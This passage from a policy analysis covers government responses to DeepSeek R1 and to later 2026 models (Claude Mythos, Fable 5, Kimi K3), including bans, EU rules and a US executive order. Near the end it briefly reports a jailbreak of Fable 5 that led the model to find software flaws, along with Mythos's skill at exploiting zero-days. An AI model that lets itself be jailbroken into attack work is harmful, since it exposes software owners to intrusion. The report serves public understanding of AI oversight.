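| Security flaws, including weak safeguards | Virginia, Homeland Security | Yes |
| Dangerous abilities | Nobody, as a main ground | Yes |

Two of the five grounds would apply to the American model, but officials relied on only one of them. Even that one was secondary in Homeland Security's order, where most of the argument was about data. Johnson notes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models, because American companies also collect personal information and receive whatever users type. DeepSeek differs from those companies in which government can demand the data.

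Leaving dangerous abilities off the list is partly justified, because R1 showed little sign of them. It also means the bans would have looked much the same if R1 had been far more dangerous, or not dangerous at all.

### Apps, weights and American servers

DeepSeek's app sends employees' questions to the company's servers, where the model generates the answers. Blocking the app stops that transfer and protects against any flaws in the app. But if an agency downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers, the questions don't have to reach DeepSeek, because the model's weights are a file of numbers that cannot send data by themselves.

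Several American companies already offer DeepSeek's models this way. Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, names Snowflake and Vercel among the American companies that have built DeepSeek's technology into their products. How far each measure reaches such copies depends on its wording:

| Measure | What it covers | Does it cover R1 on an American server? |
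|---|---|---|
| House bill and section 6604 | DeepSeek's application and its successors | Probably not, if the host is unconnected to DeepSeek |
| Section 1532 | Any AI that DeepSeek developed, and successor AI | Yes, for the Pentagon and its contractors |
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek's products and third-party products developed with them | Probably, for civilian agencies |
| Hawley's bill | Imports of Chinese AI technology | Probably, if a download is an import |

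Even the broader wording is difficult to apply when an American company downloads R1, trains it further and sells the result under a new name. Freshfields warns that the ban on "successor" AI raises complex questions about scope. A rule based on who developed a model gets harder to apply each time someone changes the model, while a test of how the model behaves would work equally well on every version.

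There are also reasons to extend the bans to R1's weights. Even when the model runs on an American server, its answers favor the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and an attacker who hijacks an agent built on it could steal data.

None of these measures can stop a private person from downloading R1. Hawley's bill would have made downloading it punishable by prison, but only for people subject to American law. Criminals abroad could still use the model, as could determined criminals in the United States.

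### Are the bans justified?

The case for keeping DeepSeek's own service off government devices is strong. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and DeepSeek keeps its users' data in China. An official who wants a memo shortened may paste the whole thing into the chatbot. Details that are harmless individually could, when combined across thousands of employees, reveal what an agency is planning, and DeepSeek could hand them over without its users finding out.

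The Global Times complains that Mullin's accusations rely on words such as "may" and that nobody has shown any harm. That objection would be good against a criminal charge but is weaker against a purchasing decision, because governments don't have to wait for a leak before choosing another supplier. Employees also lose little, since American companies sell comparable models. This defense of the bans does not apply to Hawley's penalties, because a researcher who runs R1 on her own computer sends no data to China.

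The bans do much less about the weaknesses in the model itself. American models did better in CAISI's tests because of their developers' choices, and the bans don't require developers to keep making those choices.

The administration has also been willing to exclude an American AI company from government work. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the executive branch called the company a supply-chain risk, as Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports. Trump's order followed a months-long dispute with the Pentagon over the limits Anthropic had placed on how its customers could use Claude.

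## Responses in Europe and other allied countries

European governments had no lead over China in AI to defend. Many European officials and companies took R1 as good news, because if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI cheaply, perhaps a French or German one could too. But they still saw R1 mainly as a matter of competition. Europe's strictest safety duties for AI developers came from a law the EU had passed before R1.

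### The Paris summit

Political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. Britain had hosted the first of these summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish how they would measure and limit severe risks from their models.

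The French agenda was broader. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing, lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), attention shifted "almost exclusively, to competition".

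R1 explains only part of this shift. Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025), a reprinted Politico article, describes a mid-January lunch where French tech bosses warned President Emmanuel Macron that Europe risked losing the AI race. Stargate then made French ambitions look small, and DeepSeek revived hopes that the biggest spender would not automatically win. French officials began to treat the summit as a showcase for European start-ups, and one European official compared it to the Cannes film festival.

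But Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, told French deputies on 5 February that her team had chosen the round-table titles well before the previous two weeks. She was answering a deputy who noticed that one title used the word "efficient", a favourite of the Trump administration. She also said that Macron had decided to hold the summit more than a year earlier, and that it aimed to make AI more concrete with examples from health and industry. The agenda had moved away from catastrophic risk before R1 came out, so R1 and Stargate mostly changed the tone.

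US Vice-President JD Vance made the break with Bletchley explicit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. He also said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), and that the United States led in AI and planned to keep it that way (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*).

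Vance did discuss one danger in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, where he accuses foreign adversaries of using AI software "to rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech". Critics were making the same charges against DeepSeek. He proposed blocking the adversaries and protecting American AI, which required nothing of American developers.

#### The declaration

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's final declaration. Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) lists China, Australia, Canada and Japan among the signatories. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, and supported new bodies to study its effects on energy and jobs. A short paragraph on safety mentions the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and the voluntary commitments that companies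 made there, but contains no new commitments.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for different reasons. The Trump administration opposed international regulation of AI in general. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Neither reason depended on R1. The refusals embarrassed France diplomatically but made little difference to safety duties, because the declaration did not create any.

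### A lead at risk or a chance to catch up

The two most prominent European speakers in Paris did not mention DeepSeek. Macron spoke about investment, nuclear electricity and simpler rules. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said that "the AI race is far from over". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had used almost the same words about DeepSeek two weeks earlier, according to the news aggregator fm.kiselev.is. Her speech may therefore reflect the Commission's view of R1, though politicians tend to say this when they are behind.

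A French summit official said the news from China showed that it was not "game over" for Europe, according to The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race* (2025). Laurent Daudet, head of the French AI company LightOn, told AFP that "to innovate, you don't need $500 billion", in a report carried by Space Daily. Bouverot told the deputies that DeepSeek had shown how open source gives newcomers a cheaper and more agile route, which the French company Mistral had already chosen. She added that France should develop such models that reflected its own values, since DeepSeek's could give slanted answers on political questions.

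heise online's *AI summit in Paris* contrasts this hope with the frayed nerves in the United States. Americans and Europeans were reacting to the same fact, that a company with fewer resources had nearly caught up with OpenAI. That is bad news for whoever is ahead and encouraging for whoever is behind. The Brussels think tank behind Bruegel's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025) considered R1 good in principle for the EU, as a follower, but expected AI to split into American and Chinese worlds and leave Europe with a difficult choice between them.

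Cheaper methods let a European company build what only the richest laboratories could build before, and R1's open weights gave it a free starting point. But OpenAI and Google could use the same methods with far more chips, so the methods alone would not close Europe's gap with them. In *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, Pajot (2025) called R1 an optimisation of existing technology and doubted DeepSeek's figures, but thought R1 was a good reason to question a business model based only on ever more computing power. Politico reported that French technology companies were unsure whether DeepSeek had proved Mistral right or put it out of business.

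Some Europeans also used R1 to argue for regulation. In *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe’s AI innovators?* (Kroet and Khatsenkova, 2025), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at Leuven University, said that regulation "does not need to stand in the way of innovation", since DeepSeek had succeeded despite the chip controls. In Washington, David Sacks drew nearly the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek's example is weak support for Smuha's argument, though, because a shortage of chips and a duty to test a model are very different burdens, and coping with the first is little evidence of how much the second would hinder a developer.

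### InvestAI

On the second day of the summit, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). A group of more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, had pledged €150 billion of this the day before, and von der Leyen offered to "top up" their pledge with €50 billion from the EU. The EU's share included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models.

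Even the public money was not all new. Proto Thema's *European Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission would take its first contribution from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. According to a later report, heise online's *EU Commission*, it was unclear how much EU money would eventually go into the gigafactories. In December 2025 the Commission and the European Investment Bank were still signing an agreement on how to help finance them.

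Macron announced a further €109 billion of private investment in France. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he compares the sum with "some big recent announcements made in the US" and calls it "the right scale" for a country of France's size. That is roughly $1,600 per inhabitant, compared with about $1,500 in the US for Stargate's $500 billion. A few days earlier he had told Ataman and Quest of CNN that Europe was "not in the race today", but in Paris he said, "We are back in the race now."

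Stargate seems to have influenced these plans more than R1 did. The Commission planned gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, nearly 50 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If European leaders had concluded from DeepSeek that they could do more with less, they might have put most of the money into research and small, efficient models instead. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) had warned that Stargate's spending on infrastructure already risked looking out of touch after DeepSeek.

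The gigafactories are defensible, since cheaper methods make each chip more useful. Von der Leyen also wanted smaller companies to share the machines, so that developers would compete on innovation and "not just on their access to chips". That aim is closer to the European reading of R1, but the Commission had begun opening its supercomputers to start-ups in 2024, before R1's release.

### EU rules on AI

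The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025, six months after R1 became famous. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against intruders and report serious incidents.

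The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Training V3 and R1 together took only about a third of that number of operations. R1 therefore escapes the Act's strictest duties unless the Commission classifies it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Open models below the threshold are also exempt from much of the documentation. R1 exposed the same weakness in both thresholds, since a capable model can fall below them.

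Still, these duties add constraints on European developers such as Mistral as well as on foreign companies that sell in the EU. In July 2025, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule.

The Commission was more accommodating about the rest of the Act. On 19 November 2025 it proposed to delay the duties for "high-risk" uses, in which a mistake by an AI system could seriously harm someone:

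| Duties | Original start | Latest start under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Such a change needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission proposed it mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the cost of EU rules in general. The proposal has a negative sign because it would postpone duties on European companies, but it would leave the tests for the most powerful models in place.

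#### The liability directive

The Commission had already listed another AI law, the AI liability directive, for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, published during the Paris summit. Someone who sues over harm from an AI system usually has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody outside the company can see how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harmful output.

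The timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Vance, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that it was due to American pressure. The official reason was that the Parliament and the member states were unlikely to agree on the text, which had made little progress since 2022. A revised EU law on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and fills part of the gap. Withdrawing the directive removed no existing duty, but it prevented a rule that would have made carelessness more expensive.

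#### The Draghi report

The push for simpler rules began before R1. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness. He blamed low investment and burdensome regulation, including overlaps between the AI Act and data protection law. In late January 2025 the Commission published its plan for acting on his advice, the Competitiveness Compass, which Social Europe's *China’s DeepSeek Is Changing the AI Race* describes as focused mainly on simplifying regulation. The plan came out within days of the fall in technology shares, but von der Leyen had promised it the previous November. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules.

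Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the change a "partial regulatory rollback" and asks whether it might weaken the EU's credibility as a defender of digital rights. R1 probably made the rollback easier to defend, because it made the risk of falling behind seem more urgent. But when von der Leyen promised in Paris to "cut red tape" and Macron promised to simplify rules, both were repeating commitments motivated by years of slow growth and American dominance in technology, which would have been reasons to act even without R1.

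Shortly before the summit, France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told a parliamentary hearing that it pools the work of existing public bodies and cooperates with safety institutes abroad (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). INESIA can help check whether models comply with the AI Act but imposes no duties of its own. At the same hearing, Chappaz promised to apply the Act in a "balanced" way that favoured innovation.

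### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain also turned towards growth before R1. On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which promised more computing power and faster adoption of AI. After the fall in share prices, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said people would have to make their own choice about using DeepSeek because the government had not had time to understand it fully. He also pointed out that the model had censorship built in. His remarks were more cautious than Trump's, but he was worried about a Chinese product rather than reasoning models in general.

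On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect the public while using AI to grow the economy. Four months later, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

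Britain's AI Safety Institute changed less than its new name, the AI Security Institute, suggested. It had already been studying weapons and cyberattacks, and it continued to test advanced models by agreement with their developers. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. The renaming is therefore not evidence that the government had become either more or less concerned about AI risk.

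Britain's delay of an AI law mattered more. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In early 2025 ministers put off the bill, reportedly to stay in step with the Trump administration. If that was the reason, R1 affected British safety policy at most indirectly, by strengthening the administration's case against regulation.

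### Data protection orders

Some of the fastest official action against DeepSeek came from European data protection authorities. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law of 2016 that covers any company offering services to people in the EU. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) sets out what the Italian authority did in three days:

1. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis it used them, and whether it stored them in China.
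2. On 29 January DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.
3. On 30 January the authority confirmed that the app was gone but found that the website still worked for registered users in Italy. It concluded that the GDPR did apply and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

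The authority found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, to explain its legal basis for using personal data, and to appoint a representative in the EU. Its privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English. The authority also treated storing data in China as a breach of security rules. It opened a full investigation at the same time, so the order was not its final decision.

None of these breaches concerns what R1 can do or which requests it refuses. The order applies only to DeepSeek's own service, not to downloaded copies of R1. Italy's competition authority later examined whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that the model's answers might be false. It closed that case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

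Germany acted more slowly and through a different law. On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to either stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The act requires both companies to examine such a report promptly but lets them decide whether to remove the app.

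Kamp's case relied on the GDPR, which lets a company send data abroad only if the data stay about as well protected as in the EU. The Commission has formally accepted that American companies that join a special scheme meet this standard, but not that China does, so DeepSeek had to show that its own safeguards were sufficient. Kamp found that it had not shown this convincingly, given the Chinese authorities' wide powers to demand data from companies.

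South Korea's privacy regulator got further by negotiating. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in mid-February 2025. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a Chinese cloud company. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

These authorities apply the same law to companies from any country, unlike the American bans on DeepSeek's products. Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI changed how it informed users and handled their data. Macron defended a similar principle during the summit. He ruled out banning DeepSeek and saw no sense in rejecting a technology "because of where it comes from", according to Storyboard18's *French President Emmanuel Macron rules out banning China’s DeepSeek* (2025).

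### Australia's ban

Australia's response was closer to the American one. On 4 February 2025 the Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove all DeepSeek products, apps and web services from their systems and devices and to block reinstallation. Tony Burke, the minister, said that the security agencies had judged DeepSeek an unacceptable risk to government technology. He insisted that the approach did not depend on a product's country of origin, but the main concern was that a foreign government could demand the data. Private citizens could still use the app.

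A week later Australia signed the Paris declaration alongside China. It evidently saw no conflict between keeping DeepSeek's chatbot off officials' computers and agreeing with China on general principles for AI.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, although the government also decided to set up an AI safety institute. By then ministers hoped AI would raise productivity, and business groups had argued that new rules would hinder this.

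## Two later tests: Claude Mythos and Kimi K3

In 2026 the Trump administration had to respond to two more jumps in AI capability. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap model that beat leading American ones on some tests. The two releases make a useful comparison with R1 because Trump was still president and David Sacks still advised him, although Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March.

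### What Mythos could do

Mythos was exceptionally good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Anthropic used it to find thousands of them in a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also turn such flaws into working attacks if a user told it to.

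Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool to find those flaws and break in.

Anthropic withheld the details of most of its findings because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Outsiders could therefore check only a small part of the evidence. But *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that came close to Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. This made it hard to dismiss Mythos as one company's marketing.

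### From the bankers' meeting to a draft order

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they wanted to understand what Mythos could do to the financial sector. After R1's release, by contrast, Trump had spoken of a "wake-up call" for industry.

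According to Kahn, the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, in an "ad hoc licensing process" for this one model. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5.

In early May CAISI, the government's testing body, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to test their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, on a possible executive order. Hassett wanted developers to release such models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug".

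The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. A similar system for AI would have been far stricter than Biden's order, which only required companies to report their test results. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked Hassett and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

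Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep CAISI in charge, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. They had classified information and expertise in cyberattacks that CAISI lacked. Congress had set aside up to $10 million to expand CAISI that year.

### The cancelled signing

By May officials had drafted an order and briefed the leading AI companies on it. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

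Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Although an American model had prompted the order, he gave competition with China as his reason to stop.

Sacks had called Trump that morning. He reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Kahn adds that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made similar calls. Both run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a commercial interest in avoiding delays. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same interest but supported the voluntary system.

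Trump may have had a simpler motive. One person told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (people who expect AI to end in disaster). If so, talk of China may have been a convenient justification for a decision he would have made anyway.

Frazier and Rozenshtein took the objections to the order seriously. A company that waits 90 days for a review releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. Neil Chilson, of the think tank Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, and CAISI might not have had the staff to review so many. Officials who helped choose which companies got early access could also favour some over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought an order was worth these drawbacks, because without one the government would go on getting access through private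 arrangements, with no stable rules.

Trump's own supporters were also pressing him to sign something. That week his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns on AI safety, so its questions may have encouraged such answers, but Kahn notes that other polls also found most Republicans worried about AI.

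### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a slightly weaker version on 2 June, twelve days after he cancelled the ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, begins by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Most of the order is about defending computers:

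- The Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue new directives for civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.
- The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would coordinate their search for flaws and distribute the repairs.
- The Attorney General had to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

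The section on advanced models gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary review. It would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of skill in computer attacks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
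4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen important systems first.

A developer can decline to take part at any point. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It neither adds nor removes duties for American developers, so it has no sign in the sense used here.

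The review was better designed than Biden's order in that the NSA would measure what a model can do rather than how much computation its training took. A capable model could not fall below the threshold just because its training used little computation. But the tests cover only computer attacks, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not put a model over the threshold. And because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

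Accounts of how far Sacks weakened the order differ. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the cancelled May draft as stricter. It credits Sacks with the 30-day window and the voluntary framework, and says that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against licensing. But the May draft's framework was already voluntary, and the draft contained that clause, which Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted a week before the signing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical. Sacks may have won those points before 21 May. The main change after the cancellation was the shortening of the window from 90 days to 30.

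That cut could matter for security. Almost all of the flaws Mythos found were still unrepaired after Anthropic had been searching for weeks, so a month is a short head start. The trusted partners would have some more time before a public release, but the order sets no minimum.

### Was the order a reversal?

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* treats the order as a defeat for opponents of regulation. It argues that after Mythos they could no longer credibly deny that AI could become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that any government would have had to act, even one as friendly to the industry as Trump's. Transformer expected companies to face "immense pressure" to join the voluntary scheme. It also noted that Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed the risks of AI, was now urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk".

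CSIS concluded almost the opposite, that "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, still prevailed in the White House. It argued that the order would change little in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to CAISI's tests. It also noted that the order gave Wiles, a political adviser, a role in the process for designating models, while departments with more technical expertise only had to be consulted on some of the work.

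*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives a third assessment, closer to Transformer's. It cites a presidential memorandum of 6 June that requires "rigorous" testing of AI systems across the national security agencies. But the memorandum also tells those agencies to adopt AI faster. The tests, much like those in the 2025 defence law, protect the government as a user of AI and don't apply to a developer that sells only to the public.

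CSIS was right about the order's text, which requires nothing of developers. Transformer was right that officials who had dismissed the danger now took it seriously enough to want early access to new models. Transformer's prediction that dangerous models would force the government to act held up better than CSIS's view that Mythos had changed very little. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

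### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a commercial product with safeguards against use in computer attacks. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

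The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies could hardly release new models. It had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to develop, and to catch successful attacks quickly by monitoring use. The American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of attack skills.

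Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter contained nothing to counter its account. The administration may also have had a political motive, since it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and, as Kahn had found in May, treated OpenAI more leniently. Still, the same officials had been worried about Mythos since April and may have feared that a small jailbreak would lead to a bigger one.

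The government could act so quickly because Anthropic kept the models on its own servers. A similar order could not have withdrawn R1, because its weights were already public.

The directive also shows that the June order's clause against licensing gave developers little protection. The clause limited only what officials could do under that section, and they used export controls instead. A year after dropping Biden's diffusion rule, the administration was applying them, without a published standard, to a closed model.

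Officials lifted the block in two steps. On 26 June they let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared both models by 1 July, after a security review.

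The block ended in less than three weeks and created no lasting duty for other developers. While in force, it had a strongly positive sign, because the government had acted on safety grounds to stop an American company from offering a product. In the same statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

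### Kimi K3 and the return of the China argument

Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after the White House cleared Anthropic's models. Axios reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). It was the first Chinese model to lead the front-end ranking. It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the Arena site's broader text ranking, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

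K3's price gap was much smaller than that of R1, which had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1. K3's quality was the bigger surprise. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that K3 and a new Alibaba model had "seemingly" cut the American lead from months to weeks.

Arena rankings are a weak basis for that estimate because they record which answers people prefer. In April, CAISI's wider set of tests had put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind. A lead in front-end coding is also little evidence that K3 has the hacking skill that alarmed officials in Mythos.

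#### Sacks's argument in July

Sacks called K3's results "concerning" the day after the release. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. He wanted "permissionless innovation", as in the early years of the internet, with "targeted" measures against particular risks.

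American approval rules cannot explain K3's success. When Moonshot released it, the voluntary review had existed only on paper for six weeks, and agencies had two more weeks to design it. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models that failed independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's global revenue, had not been adopted. The one severe restriction, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had lasted less than three weeks.

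Sacks had a better argument about the future. A 30-day review would use up at most an eighth of an eight-month American lead, but it could use up all of a four-week lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model during a review.

But a short lead also makes early testing more useful. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model as dangerous as Mythos four weeks after an American one appears. Hospitals and banks then have four weeks to repair their software, plus whatever time the review gave them. Sacks considered how the delay would hurt American companies but not how it would help the people who would have to defend themselves.

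He also blamed the push for controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals more. The suspicion is reasonable, because large laboratories can afford safety tests more easily than start-ups. A law can reduce the problem by covering only the biggest spenders, an approach some members of Congress had already adopted.

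#### Distillation and bans on Chinese models

K3 also renewed the complaint that Chinese companies copy American models. On 23 July the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill from two Democrats and two Republicans against "distillation attacks from foreign adversaries". The bill would let AI companies and researchers share information about such attacks and other security threats, with safeguards against collusion between competitors. It would help American companies protect their models but would not require them to make those models safer.

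Chow describes American policy that week as at a crossroads. Policymakers had not settled whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States, or how tightly to control access to the best American models, which had been the issue with Mythos. Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank AEI said, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

A general ban on models like K3 would have deprived American companies of a cheap product that they could run and alter on their own machines. It would not have kept the weights from attackers abroad. The administration's later measures, the order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies and the November rule on rented chips, were much narrower than such a ban.

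### The three releases side by side

| | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2025 | April 2026, to selected partners | July 2026 |
| Developer's country | China | United States | China |
| Kind of ability | Reasoning close to o1's at a much lower price | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Front-end coding and general text at a lower price |
| First official description | A "wake-up call" for industry (Trump) | A possible threat to the financial sector (Bessent and Powell) | "Concerning", with the AI race at stake (Sacks) |
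| Duties on US developers | None | Voluntary review; temporary block on two later Anthropic models | None tied to K3 |
| Promotion | Federal support for American open models | Better AI tools for defending computers | Sacks's call for more infrastructure, energy and exports |
| Measures against China | Bans on DeepSeek's products; tighter chip rules, later partly reversed | None aimed at China alone | Bill on distillation; debate about restricting open models |

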